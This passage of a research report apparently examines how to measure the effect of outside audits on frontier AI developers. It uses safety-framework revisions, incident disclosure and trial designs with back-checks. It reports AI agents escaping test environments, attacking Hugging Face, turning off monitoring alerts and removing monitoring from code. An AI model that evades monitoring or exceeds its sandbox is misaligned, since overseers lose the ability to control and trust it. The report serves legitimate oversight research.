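One of the weakened commitments was OpenAI's promise to keep enabling external research and government access. In the next version, OpenAI kept only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and its 12-item list of changes did not mention this change.

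Language models did much of the coding, so the results should be treated with some caution. A Claude model helped with the first pass over all 710 commitments, and Zhu individually checked 244 of them at that stage. Other runs and other Claude models then tested the results, but no second person coded the documents independently. The models mostly agreed on whether a change was material. They agreed much less on whether a developer had properly announced it, and agreement for two Claude models there was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Still, in a sample of 50 commitments, those two models gave strict rates of 52% and 55%, close to the 58% from Zhu's final codes.

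The strict rate also depends on the unit of counting. A developer that rewrites one section may change six commitments but describe the changes in a single sentence. When Zhu counted sections instead of commitments, the strict rate fell from 64% to 49%.

*Silent Revision* doesn't estimate the effect of audits, since it has no audited and unaudited groups to compare. The rate was 60% across the three revisions before California's law took effect in January 2026, and 67% across the five after. Zhu rightly draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions. But the method gives future studies an outcome that developers can't hide, because anyone with both versions can check it.

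An auditor who works only from the current text will treat every unannounced weakening as the normal standard. A marked-up copy of the old version would prevent this. Anthropic has published one for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. In the one marked-up revision that Zhu traced, the copy showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries omitted two.

### When incidents happened and when the public heard

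Incidents involving AI agents seem to offer a more direct measure of safety than changes in documents. They reach the public only if somebody notices them and somebody then discloses them. If d is the share of recorded incidents that the company makes public,

public incidents = true incidents × s × d

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, gives a rough idea of d. The state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents in which it acknowledged losing control of its agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, d was at most 27/80, or about 34%. If OpenAI had also noticed only half of all incidents, the public would have heard about roughly one in six.

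An audit could change d without changing anything else. If outside evaluators persuaded a company to publish all 80 incidents instead of 27, the public count would nearly triple even though its agents had behaved no differently. The figures also omit the number of tests, so they don't give a rate.

The California Attorney General also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped their test environment. If a court upheld the first claim, that would establish violations of the kind this report considers. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. It also says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address such behaviour.

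The dates of individual incidents show how long problems can stay hidden. In the table, "by" means "no later than". The June entry is an allegation from California's complaint.

| Incident | Occurred | Discovered | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic contractors' chats ran without bioweapon filters | By February | After the February risk report | Later in 2026 |
| Anthropic models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
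| OpenAI models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites | June | By 16 November | By 16 November |
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | July | Days later, when Hugging Face told OpenAI | 21 July |
| An OpenAI agent turned off monitoring alerts | 3 October | 3 October | 20 October |
| An OpenAI agent removed monitoring from code | 6 October | 6 October | 20 October |

The dates for the three break-ins come from a July 2026 Anadolu Agency report. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also said its systems hacked into places they should not have, but gives no date. Google's absence from the table is not evidence that its agents behaved better.

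The table is weak evidence that OpenAI got much faster at finding problems, even though the company learned of the July attack from the victim and noticed both October incidents the same day. The list was made in mid-November, so it includes only October incidents discovered within about six weeks. Any October incident that takes six months to discover is still missing. A fair comparison would use the same waiting period for every incident, for example by counting only those discovered within 30 days.

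OpenAI's monitoring system had to notice the October changes to its own alerts and code, whereas the July attack took place partly on another company's computers. Detecting one kind of incident quickly therefore doesn't imply that OpenAI would detect the other quickly.

### Did the July attack expose older incidents?

Dyck and colleagues used the fall of Arthur Andersen to estimate how much corporate fraud normally goes unnoticed. The attack on Hugging Face might allow a similar estimate for AI developers if it led people to search for earlier incidents.

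The attack clearly led to more searching at OpenAI. KPBS reports that outside researchers and the company found further incidents afterwards. On 16 September, OpenAI introduced a system for reporting misaligned behaviour and published six reports on behaviour it saw in the previous six months, according to its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. About four of those months came before 21 July, when the company disclosed the attack.

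A group of state attorneys general demanded more openness from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents during that investigation, so the attack probably helped bring about the disclosure, even if OpenAI had already recorded many of the incidents privately.

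Other discoveries had different causes. In April, three months before the attack, an outsider told Anthropic about a separate problem on its contractor platforms. OpenAI's October incidents were new, so they are not evidence of how many older ones the company had missed. The METR and Redwood pilot, which began on the day OpenAI disclosed the attack, was a search for weaknesses in monitoring, not for past incidents.

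To estimate a detection rate, researchers would need to know when each of the 80 or more incidents happened and when OpenAI first recorded it. If 60 had happened before 21 July and OpenAI had recorded 15 of them by then, its detection rate up to that date would appear to be 25%. The true rate would be lower if the later search also missed some incidents. But OpenAI might eventually have found some of the other 45 without the attack, so 25% could also understate the share of incidents it would normally catch.

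California says OpenAI has refused to give the state this kind of detail. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the case continues, a court could order OpenAI to hand over the dates but might keep them confidential.

Anthropic and Meta may offer a cleaner comparison than OpenAI, because part of the extra scrutiny they faced came from another company's incident, as it did for Andersen's other clients after Enron. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins, the earliest of which dated from April, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that Anthropic looked for them because of the attack.

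Even so, new auditors searched the accounts of Andersen's former clients, while an AI developer searching its own records decides how hard to look and which results to publish.

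## Can new laws and voluntary agreements serve as natural experiments?

In a natural experiment, an outside event gives a treatment to some units but not to similar ones, for reasons unrelated to how they behave. Arthur Andersen's collapse was one because it forced only that firm's clients to change auditors. New laws and agreements will lead to audits of some AI developers earlier than others, and researchers may be able to compare the two groups.

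### Who gets an auditor, and when

Illinois made outside audits compulsory when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the third state to impose reporting duties on large AI developers and the first to add a yearly audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit requirement to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

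The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Act, which covers safety frameworks, transparency reports and public statements about risk. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's ordinary system.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use similar definitions and thresholds (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), and neither requires an annual outside audit (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them, NPR reports. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must keep a safety framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office.

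The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed it and promised four layers of control: internal monitoring, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the first deadlines, which are the same for all six.

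| Rule | Developers covered | Outside audit | Reporting | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | No | Framework, risk and incident reports | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | No | Similar to California | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits above $500 million revenue | Yes, every year | Incident reports from all frontier developers | Incident reports 2027, audits 2028 |
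| EU code of practice | Companies that sign | Recommended by the AI Act | Framework updates to the AI Office | In force |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Yes, but voluntary | Auditor reports to the company's board | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

As drafted in 2025, California's SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify developers that opt in, much as Fathom proposes, and its AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state. Neither draft would require frontier developers to hire an auditor, so neither bill would determine which developers are audited.

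Researchers can't estimate the effect of audits by comparing states with different laws. A developer usually trains one model and follows one set of internal practices for customers everywhere, so an audit required by Illinois would change its conduct in Indiana too. Researchers have to compare companies instead, and there are very few of them.

### Reporting duties raise the count without an audit

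The rules in California, New York and the EU mostly require developers to assess and disclose their risks, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. These requirements can raise the number of recorded violations even without a third-party audit.

The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later, in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). From 2027 every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one occurred. The RAISE Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Because Illinois's audits start later, they can't be the direct cause of a rise in reported incidents in 2027.

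Audited and unaudited developers will have the same duty to report, which helps, but comparing them can still mislead if they used to disclose different shares of their incidents. Suppose one developer disclosed a third of the incidents it recorded and another disclosed 80%, and a new law makes both disclose everything. The first developer's public count triples, while the second's rises by 25%. To a researcher comparing the counts, the first developer's incidents would appear to have risen 2.4-fold relative to the second's, although neither had changed its conduct.

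The Illinois definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An event like the attack on Hugging Face might not qualify. The state's incident count could therefore stay near zero for years, whether or not developers are audited.

### Difference-in-differences with changing detection

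A difference-in-differences study subtracts the change at unaudited developers from the change at audited ones. When violations are hidden, logarithms show what goes wrong. Since r = V × s,

log r = log V + log s

Let Δ stand for the change between the period before the audits and the period after. Then

(Δ log r₁ − Δ log r₀) = (Δ log V₁ − Δ log V₀) + (Δ log s₁ − Δ log s₀)

Researchers can calculate the left side from recorded violations. The first bracket on the right equals the effect of the audits if, without them, true violations would have changed by the same proportion in both groups. The second bracket is the bias, which is the change in log detection at audited developers minus the change at other developers.

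Suppose recorded incidents rise from 4 to 10 at audited developers and from 5 to 6 at the others, while the number of deployments stays the same. Incidents grew by a factor of 2.5 in the first group and 1.2 in the second, an apparent relative rise of 108% (2.5/1.2 ≈ 2.08). If auditing doubled detection and detection elsewhere stayed the same, the true relative change in violations is 2.08/2 = 1.04, or +4%. If auditing tripled detection, it is 2.08/3 = 0.69, or −31%. The same records are therefore consistent with audits failing badly, doing almost nothing or preventing nearly a third of violations, depending on how much auditing increased detection.

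Using logarithms removes the bias from detection rates that differ between groups but stay constant over time. For example, the bias is zero if one group finds 50% of its violations throughout and the other finds 20%. Measuring in percentage points would leave this bias, because a 10-point rise in true violations in both groups would appear as 5 points in one and 2 in the other.

The estimate also depends on the number of deployments. If audited developers had run 50% more deployments in the second period than in the first, while the others ran the same number in both, the apparent rise in the rate would be 39% instead of 108%, before any correction for detection.

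Counts this small also make the estimate very uncertain. If incidents are independent, the 95% interval for the factor of 2.08 runs from about 0.4 to 11. Even if we knew that detection hadn't changed, we couldn't tell whether audits had more than halved violations or multiplied them tenfold.

Researchers normally defend this design by showing that the two groups followed parallel trends before the treatment. That check is weaker when violations are unobserved, because recorded trends also depend on detection rates. Suppose true violations were falling by 20% a year at both developers, but only one was improving its monitoring, which raised its detection rate by 25% a year. Its recorded violations would stay flat (0.8 × 1.25 = 1) while the other's fell by 20%. Changes in detection can also make recorded trends look parallel when the true trends differ.

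### Developers near $500 million

The revenue threshold allows a different comparison, which economists call a regression discontinuity design. A developer with $510 million in revenue gets an auditor and one with $490 million doesn't, but the two are probably alike in most other ways. If violations drop sharply just above the threshold, the rule is a likely cause.

Comparing companies just above and just below the revenue threshold requires many companies close to it. Google and Meta have revenues hundreds of times higher than the threshold, and because Illinois counts affiliates' revenue, a small laboratory owned by a large company is also above it. To serve as a comparison, a company below the threshold must still have paid for a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. There may be one or two such companies in a given year, or none.

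Developers above the $500 million threshold have other duties besides the audit. In Illinois they must publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. California and New York use a similar threshold. A drop in violations above $500 million would reflect the combined effect of the audit and the other duties. It would also be weak evidence about the effect on companies the size of Google. A developer might also delay some sales until January to stay below the threshold.

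Researchers could still learn from following a company as it grows past the threshold. For example, a company that earned $400 million in 2027 and $700 million in 2028 would qualify at the start of 2029, and its audit duty would begin around 1 April. But rapid growth alters a company's conduct in many other ways.

### Weighted comparisons and staggered starts

When no single unaudited developer resembles the audited one, a researcher can build a comparison from several. This method, synthetic control, weights the unaudited developers so that their average matches the audited developer's record before the audit. Suppose the audited developer had a recorded rate of 10% and two others had 6% and 14%. Weighting those two equally gives 10%. If they later record 5% and 13%, the predicted rate for the audited developer without the audit is 9%. If the audited developer records 7%, the estimated effect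 is −2 percentage points.

However, the weights match only recorded rates, and the true rates may differ. A long series of matching years would make a coincidental match less likely, but frontier developers have only a few years of comparable records. The method also fails if the audited developer's rate lies outside the range of the others. If OpenAI had recorded a higher violation rate than every unaudited company, no weighted average of their rates could match it.

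Few companies are left to weight. Among the developers whose safety frameworks Zhu traced, Microsoft and Naver did not sign the Accord. Microsoft's revenue is far above the threshold for the Illinois audit duty, so the duty will apply to it in 2028 if it has trained a large enough model.

Staggered start dates could provide comparisons in the meantime, because developers that start later can serve as an unaudited comparison group until their own audits begin. METR's team joined Anthropic in October 2026, OpenAI signed its agreements in November, and all six signatories agreed to hire an auditor by the end of December. That gap is too short to observe much, and the companies that started early chose to do so. Illinois sets no date within 2028 for the first audit report, so reports may appear in different months, but developers would again influence the timing.

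Once every developer has an auditor, using early starters as the comparison group for late ones can give badly wrong estimates if the effect of an audit grows over time. Suppose each year of auditing cuts a developer's violations by another 2 points. In the year a late starter begins, its violations fall by 2 points, but so do those of an early starter in its second year. The difference between them is zero, so the study would find no effect even though audits were helping both.

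### What six developers can prove

Researchers with few companies often use a permutation test, which asks how often a result at least as strong would arise if audits did nothing and every choice of audited companies had been equally likely. With 3 of 6 developers audited, the number of possible choices is

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

The evidence would be strongest if the three audited developers were the three that improved most. Chance alone would produce that arrangement one time in 20, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 5%. If one unaudited developer improved slightly more than the weakest of the audited three, the p-value would be at least 10%.

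More data from the same six companies can't lower this limit. Ten thousand deployments per company would make the estimate of each company's change more precise, but there would still be only 20 ways to choose which three are audited. With 12 companies and 6 audited, there are 924 ways, and the limit drops to about 0.1%. If only one of six companies is audited, the limit is 1/6, or about 17%.

Zhu faced the same limit when testing whether the form of a developer's announcement affects how many changes to its framework go unannounced. Three of the eight revisions were announced in prose and five in itemised lists. That allows 56 possible arrangements, so the p-value could not have been below 1.8%. The observed difference of eight points was well within what chance could produce.

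A permutation test also assumes that each set of developers was equally likely to be audited. Illinois's rule violates this assumption because the largest companies are always in the audited group, and the Accord violates it because the companies selected themselves.

### Volunteers choose their auditors and their moment

Companies sometimes call in outsiders after a bad year. In 2026, OpenAI brought in two METR staff members and another researcher after the Hugging Face attack, and they spent six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Suppose a developer that averages five incidents a year has eight in one year by bad luck and then calls in auditors. The expected count for the next year is still five, a fall of 38% even if the audit has no effect.

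Developers that volunteer for audits also decide how much auditing they get. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. The Accord still allows this because, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it names no common auditor and no single testing method. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the Accord. A study that marked all six signatories as "audited" would average the effects of six different treatments.

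### Preparation and imitation

Developers have had a long time to prepare for Illinois's audits. The bill requiring them passed both houses on 29 May 2026, 19 months before the audits begin, by 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). After such wide margins, companies had little reason to wait for the governor's signature to start preparing. Representative Daniel Didech, who led the bill in the House, had also proposed audits of large developers in the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

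Suppose a developer leaves 20% of its deployments unmonitored in 2025, cuts this to 14% in 2027 because it knows auditors are coming, and reaches 12% in 2028. Comparing 2028 with 2027 puts the audit law's effect at 2 percentage points, which misses the earlier improvement. Comparing 2028 with 2025 gives 8 points but includes the effects of everything else that happened in 2026. Outside review also began before it was required. METR published its review of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, so Anthropic was already under some outside scrutiny in the months before the law passed.

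Safer practices can also spread to companies without auditors. The Accord's signatories will meet regularly to set standards, and Illinois's audit reports will appear on developers' websites, where competitors can read them. If violations fall from 20% to 10% at audited developers, and from 20% to 16% at unaudited ones because they copy some of the same methods, a difference-in-differences study finds a 6-point reduction. The audits in fact reduced violations by 10 points at the audited companies and 4 at the others. This error makes audits look less useful than they are, whereas selection after a bad year makes them look more useful.

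### Everything else that happened in 2026

When the new auditors arrived, developers faced other pressures besides the incidents and California's lawsuit. In June the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and incoming committee chairs promised to investigate AI companies, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Any of these pressures could have made developers more careful.

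A difference-in-differences study removes the effect of industry-wide political pressure if that pressure affects audited and unaudited developers equally, but it doesn't remove the effect of pressure on a single company. For example, California sued OpenAI and not its competitors, so comparing OpenAI with an unaudited developer would mix the effect of the auditors with that of the lawsuit.

Several developers also paused some of their training. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and the Associated Press reported a broader pause in September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. A company that stops for 2 weeks of a 13-week quarter and doesn't catch up has about 15%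 fewer training runs in which a violation could occur, so its incident count should fall by about 15% even if its agents misbehave as often per run as before. Dividing incidents by the number of runs corrects for this, but not for the effect of safeguards that engineers added during the pause.

The 2028 date may not hold either. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would bar states from imposing new duties on third-party audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting more protective state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a separate Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. If a court or Congress blocked Illinois's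 audits late in 2027, developers would have prepared for audits that did not happen. Researchers would then have a rare chance to estimate the effect of the threat of audits alone, though most of the companies would have voluntary auditors by then.

New state laws could change the records again. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Utah legislator plans to reintroduce a bill requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

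### Which comparisons survive

These problems rule out a simple comparison of the Accord's signatories before and after they hired auditors, as well as a comparison of signatories with companies that declined to sign. Three other comparisons are more promising, each for a limited question.

Within one company, researchers can compare the work that auditors examine with the work they don't. For example, METR will examine only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A lawsuit or an election should affect the company's other training runs too, so comparing them helps separate the audit's effect from the effects of such events. Illinois's auditors will check companies' framework and transparency duties but not their separate duty to report incidents. This design can use hundreds of runs or deployments instead of six companies.

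The weakness of comparing work the auditor examines with work it doesn't is that staff may move effort towards the examined work. Suppose both kinds of work start with 20% of deployments unmonitored, and without an audit a company-wide campaign would have reduced both to 12%. With the audit, the examined work falls to 10% and the rest only to 16%. The comparison gives a 6-point improvement, but the audit has improved the examined work by 2 points and made the rest worse by 4. The comparison would work better at a company where separate teams do the two kinds of work.

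Publicly visible violations avoid the detection problem, because s is close to 1 in both groups. From 2027, Illinois requires a developer to post a transparency report on its website by the day it releases a new frontier model, and outsiders can check whether it did. From 2028, a large developer must also publish any material change to its framework within 30 days, with a justification. Researchers could compare how often audited and unaudited developers publish their transparency reports on time, before and after audits begin. However, the results would concern paperwork, and the number of companies would still limit how small the p-value could be.

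Illinois may also create a useful group in 2028 made up of large developers that didn't sign the Accord and will be audited for the first time. Researchers could compare them with frontier developers below the revenue threshold, which have the same duty to report incidents but no audit. The six signatories will already have voluntary audits when the legal requirement starts, so their results would show only what the legal audit adds.

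### What to record before 2028

Illinois will publish a list of large frontier developers, which must file disclosure statements from January 2027. A year before audits begin, the list will show which developers are due for one. It leaves out smaller frontier developers, so researchers will have to identify those themselves.

For both groups, researchers need a full year of 2027 data on the number of deployments or runs and the violations found in them. They also need the detection rates for 2027 and 2028, and nobody can measure the 2027 rate afterwards unless developers keep their records. Illinois makes developers keep an unredacted copy of each audit report for as long as a model is in use plus five years, but its audit provisions don't mention deployment logs.

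The state's incident reports will be hard to use unless the state slightly changes how it publishes the data. Each report must give the date of the incident, and because of the 72-hour rule, the filing date roughly shows when the company found out. But the law exempts the reports from public records requests, and the state's summary will be anonymous and aggregated. The first summary is due on 1 January 2029 and could combine 2027, the last year without compulsory audits, with 2028, the first year with them. The state could fix this by publishing separate totals for each year and for developers above and below the threshold. If only one developer is below the threshold, however, its total would identify it, and the state might have to give researchers the figures in confidence.

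Somebody also has to save the documents. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a framework file with changed text under the same web address or version label. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of its compliance framework from its website, so readers can see its list of changes but can't check it against the old texts. An auditor in 2028 could ask Anthropic for the old versions, but outside researchers will have only the copies somebody saved.

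## What could be randomised, and how would such a study run?

In a natural experiment, companies and lawmakers choose who or what to audit. For example, the training run that METR will examine at OpenAI is the company's largest, and it probably differs from smaller runs in its staff and its risks. If audits were assigned by lottery, audited and unaudited work would differ only by chance at the start, and researchers could calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

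### Too few companies, but many deployments

A lottery among whole companies would be the most informative, because it would include the effects of audits on release decisions and senior managers. It would also need more companies than exist. Suppose violation rates vary between developers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and audits reduce the rate by 10 points. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, each group would need about

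2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 10² ≈ 16 developers

or 32 altogether, even if researchers could see every violation. The industry has only about a dozen. Somebody would also have to stop the companies in the unaudited group from hiring auditors of their own.

A single developer contains many more units to randomise. It may run hundreds of internal deployments, and a lottery can decide which ones the auditors examine. It has fewer safeguards, such as filters against requests for help with weapons, and one safeguard may protect many deployments. A lottery could also choose among the commitments in a safety framework. Zhu traced an average of about 59 commitments for each pair of framework versions, so an auditor might check a random 30 this year. But a promise to publish a report has little in common with a promise to secure model weights, so two groups of 30 commitments could differ a lot by chance.

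Researchers can also randomise when audits happen. Auditors might read a team's logs only in randomly chosen weeks, so that researchers can compare the same team's conduct in audited and unaudited weeks. This works if conduct quickly returns to normal after an audited week, as American air pollution did between monitored days. If the improvement lasts, conduct is also better in unaudited weeks, and the study underestimates the effect.

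Deployments are probably the best units for a first trial because they are numerous and fairly alike. Some things apply to the whole company and can't be split between groups, such as its board, its chief executive's incentives and the decision to release a flagship model.

### No audit, a later audit or a deeper one

The simplest design is to audit a random half of the deployments and leave the other half unaudited until the study ends. This allows a direct comparison between the two halves for as long as the developer will tolerate leaving half unaudited.

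In a staged roll-out, auditors eventually examine every deployment, and the lottery sets only the order. With 400 deployments and 100 new audits a quarter, researchers could compare 100 audited deployments with 300 unaudited ones in the first quarter, 200 with 200 in the second, and 300 with 100 in the third. By the end of the fourth quarter, no unaudited deployments would remain for comparison. Researchers have to compare the groups within the same quarter, because the company may be improving for other reasons. Teams that know their turn is coming may also prepare for it, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

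A third possibility is to give every deployment a minimum audit, such as a check of its paperwork, and use the lottery to choose which ones also get a deeper audit, such as interviews and a close reading of the logs. This design is the easiest for a company to defend, and it would also fit Illinois's yearly audit requirement. But it estimates the effect of a deeper audit compared with a shallower one, as the Gujarat experiment did, and that effect is likely to be smaller than the effect of an audit compared with none.

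A smaller effect takes many more deployments to detect. Suppose 35% of deployments have a violation without an audit, 25% with the minimum audit and 20% with the deeper one, and researchers find 60% of violations. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, a trial comparing the deeper audit with no audit needs about 260 deployments in each group, while one comparing it with the minimum audit needs about 2,030 in each.

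For a first trial, a roll-out in two long stages seems the best compromise. Auditors would examine a random half of the deployments, and researchers would compare the two halves before auditors started on the rest. Every deployment would eventually be audited, and the comparison would be as precise as in the simplest design.

### Why an imperfect back-check can be enough

Random assignment alone does not solve the detection problem, because auditors would still add violations to the records of the audited group only. The outcome measure therefore has to exclude the auditors' findings. After the audits, a separate team checks both groups for violations in the same way, without knowing which deployments the auditors examined.

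Let s now be the share of true violations that this back-check finds. If s is the same in both groups and there are no false alarms,

r₁ = V₁ × s

r₀ = V₀ × s

and dividing one by the other gives

r₁/r₀ = V₁/V₀

Suppose the back-check covers 400 deployments in each group and finds violations in 48 of the audited ones (12%) and 84 of the others (21%). The ratio is 0.57, so the best estimate is that audits prevented 43% of violations. The detection rate cancels out of this ratio, so the estimate is the same whether the back-check finds nine violations in ten or one in three.

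The absolute effect does depend on s:

V₁ − V₀ = (r₁ − r₀)/s

Even with no information about s, this narrows the range of possible effects. The detection rate can't be above 100%, and it can't be below 21%, because V₀ would then exceed 100%. Ignoring sampling error, the effect must therefore lie between −43 and −9 points, compared with the earlier bounds of −27.5 to +16 from ordinary records.

We can estimate s from seeded violations. If the back-checkers find 60 of 100 seeded violations, s is about 60%, and the true rates are 12/0.6 = 20% and 21/0.6 = 35%. The effect is −15 points, with a 95% interval from about −24 to −6. The interval is wide almost entirely because there are few real violations, so seeding more would hardly narrow it. If real violations were harder to find than seeded ones, and the back-check caught only 40% of them, the true rates would be 30% and 52.5% and the effect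 would be −22.5 points, though the ratio of the two rates would still be 0.57.

Testing inspectors with planted changes has some support in economic theory. Duflo and colleagues cite a paper by Rahman (2012) on contracts in which an employer secretly alters what an inspector is supposed to observe, then checks whether the inspector reports the change. They considered back-checks a good substitute for such tests in Gujarat, where pollution already varied partly at random.

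### When detection differs between the groups

The result fails if audited teams learn to hide violations from the back-check. With different detection rates,

r₁/r₀ = (V₁/V₀) × (s₁/s₀)

Suppose the audits prevent no violations, so 35% of deployments have one in both groups, but the audited teams have learned which records auditors ask for and tidy them. If the back-check finds 60% of violations in the unaudited group and only 34% in the audited group, it will again record violations in 21% and 12% of deployments. A researcher who assumed equal detection would conclude that the audits had prevented 43% of violations, when the audited teams had only become better at hiding them.

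Seeded violations would not reveal whether a team is deceiving the back-checkers, because a team has no reason to hide a fault planted without its knowledge. A better defence is for back-checkers to use records that the teams can't edit, such as hardware logs and copies of monitoring data sent directly to another computer. They should also use different methods from the auditors, so that what a team learns from its audit helps it little in deceiving them.

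Detection rates can differ between audited and unaudited deployments even when everyone is honest. Suppose 100 unaudited deployments contain 35 violations, 20 easy to find and 15 hard. A back-check that catches 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones finds 18 + 3 = 21. If audits eliminate half of the easy violations and none of the hard ones, the back-check finds 9 + 3 = 12 in 100 audited deployments. The recorded ratio is again 0.57, but the true ratio is 25/35, or 0.71.

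Researchers can guard against this by sorting violations into kinds beforehand and reporting a ratio for each. Here the ratio would be 9/18 for the easy violations and 3/3 for the hard ones, which would show where the audits worked.

Audits may also make violations easier to find, for instance because audited teams start keeping better logs. Back-checkers would then detect a larger share of violations in the audited group, and the trial would underestimate the benefit. False alarms also make the benefit look smaller, even if they are equally common in both groups. If back-checkers wrongly flagged 5% of clean deployments, the recorded rates in the main example would be 16% and about 24%, and the ratio would be 0.66. Having a second person confirm each finding would reduce this error, provided that person also doesn't know the group assignments.

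### How many deployments a trial needs

The uncertainty of the ratio depends mostly on how many violations the back-check finds. If it finds x₁ in n₁ audited deployments and x₀ in n₀ others, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

√(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₀ − 1/n₀)

With 100 deployments in each group, and 12 violations in the audited group and 21 in the unaudited group, the standard error of the log risk ratio is 0.33, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.10. Audits might have prevented 70% of violations or increased them by 10%. With 400 deployments in each group, and 48 and 84 violations, the interval narrows to between 0.41 and 0.79, which excludes a ratio of 1 (no effect).

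One company can produce enough events for this. ITPro reports 80 loss-of-control incidents from California's lawsuit against OpenAI. If the company's tests had been randomly split into two equal halves, with 29 of those incidents in the audited half and 51 in the other, the ratio would again be 0.57, with an interval from about 0.36 to 0.90.

These calculations assume that each violation is independent of the rest. Deployments run by the same team share managers and habits, so a careless team may leave most of its deployments unmonitored. If the lottery assigns whole teams, each extra deployment from a team adds less information. Statisticians describe this with a number ρ, which is 0 if deployments in the same team are no more alike than any others and 1 if they are identical. With m deployments in each team, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of

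1 + (m − 1)ρ

The table applies this to the same ratio of 0.57.

| Deployments per group | Teams per group | ρ | Equivalent independent deployments | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Assigned singly | 0 | 100 | 0.30 to 1.10 |
| 400 | Assigned singly | 0 | 400 | 0.41 to 0.79 |
| 400 | 40 | 0.1 | 211 | 0.36 to 0.90 |
| 400 | 40 | 0.3 | 108 | 0.30 to 1.07 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.1 | 82 | 0.28 to 1.18 |

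With 40 teams of ten in each group and strong similarity within teams, 800 deployments provide little more information than 200 independent ones. With only ten teams in each group, the formula used for the table understates the uncertainty. A researcher should therefore estimate ρ from old records before choosing the trial's size, and prefer many small teams to a few large ones.

Several developers could also run the same trial and pool their results. Four companies with 100 deployments in each group would provide as many as one company with 400 in each group. Pooling would work even if the back-check caught a larger share of violations at one company than at another, because each company's detection rate cancels out of its own ratio.

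### From the register to the report

The study begins with a register of every deployment eligible for an audit, with its team, purpose and level of risk. The developer's staff compile it, and an outsider compares it with hardware use to look for missing entries. New deployments join the register on the day they start.

Before randomising, the researchers write down what counts as a violation. "Inadequate monitoring" is too vague, but two people could separately check for "more than one hour of agent activity without a working monitor" and agree. The researchers also fix the period that counts, such as the eight weeks after the last audit, and use the same dates for both groups. If an audited team repairs an old fault before that period begins, its deployment rightly counts as clean.

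The researchers then publish the definitions, the sample size and the planned analysis. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) recommends this kind of preregistration for AI research meant to inform policy, along with larger samples and the publication of negative results. Without preregistration, a researcher could try ten definitions of a violation and report only the one that made the audits look best.

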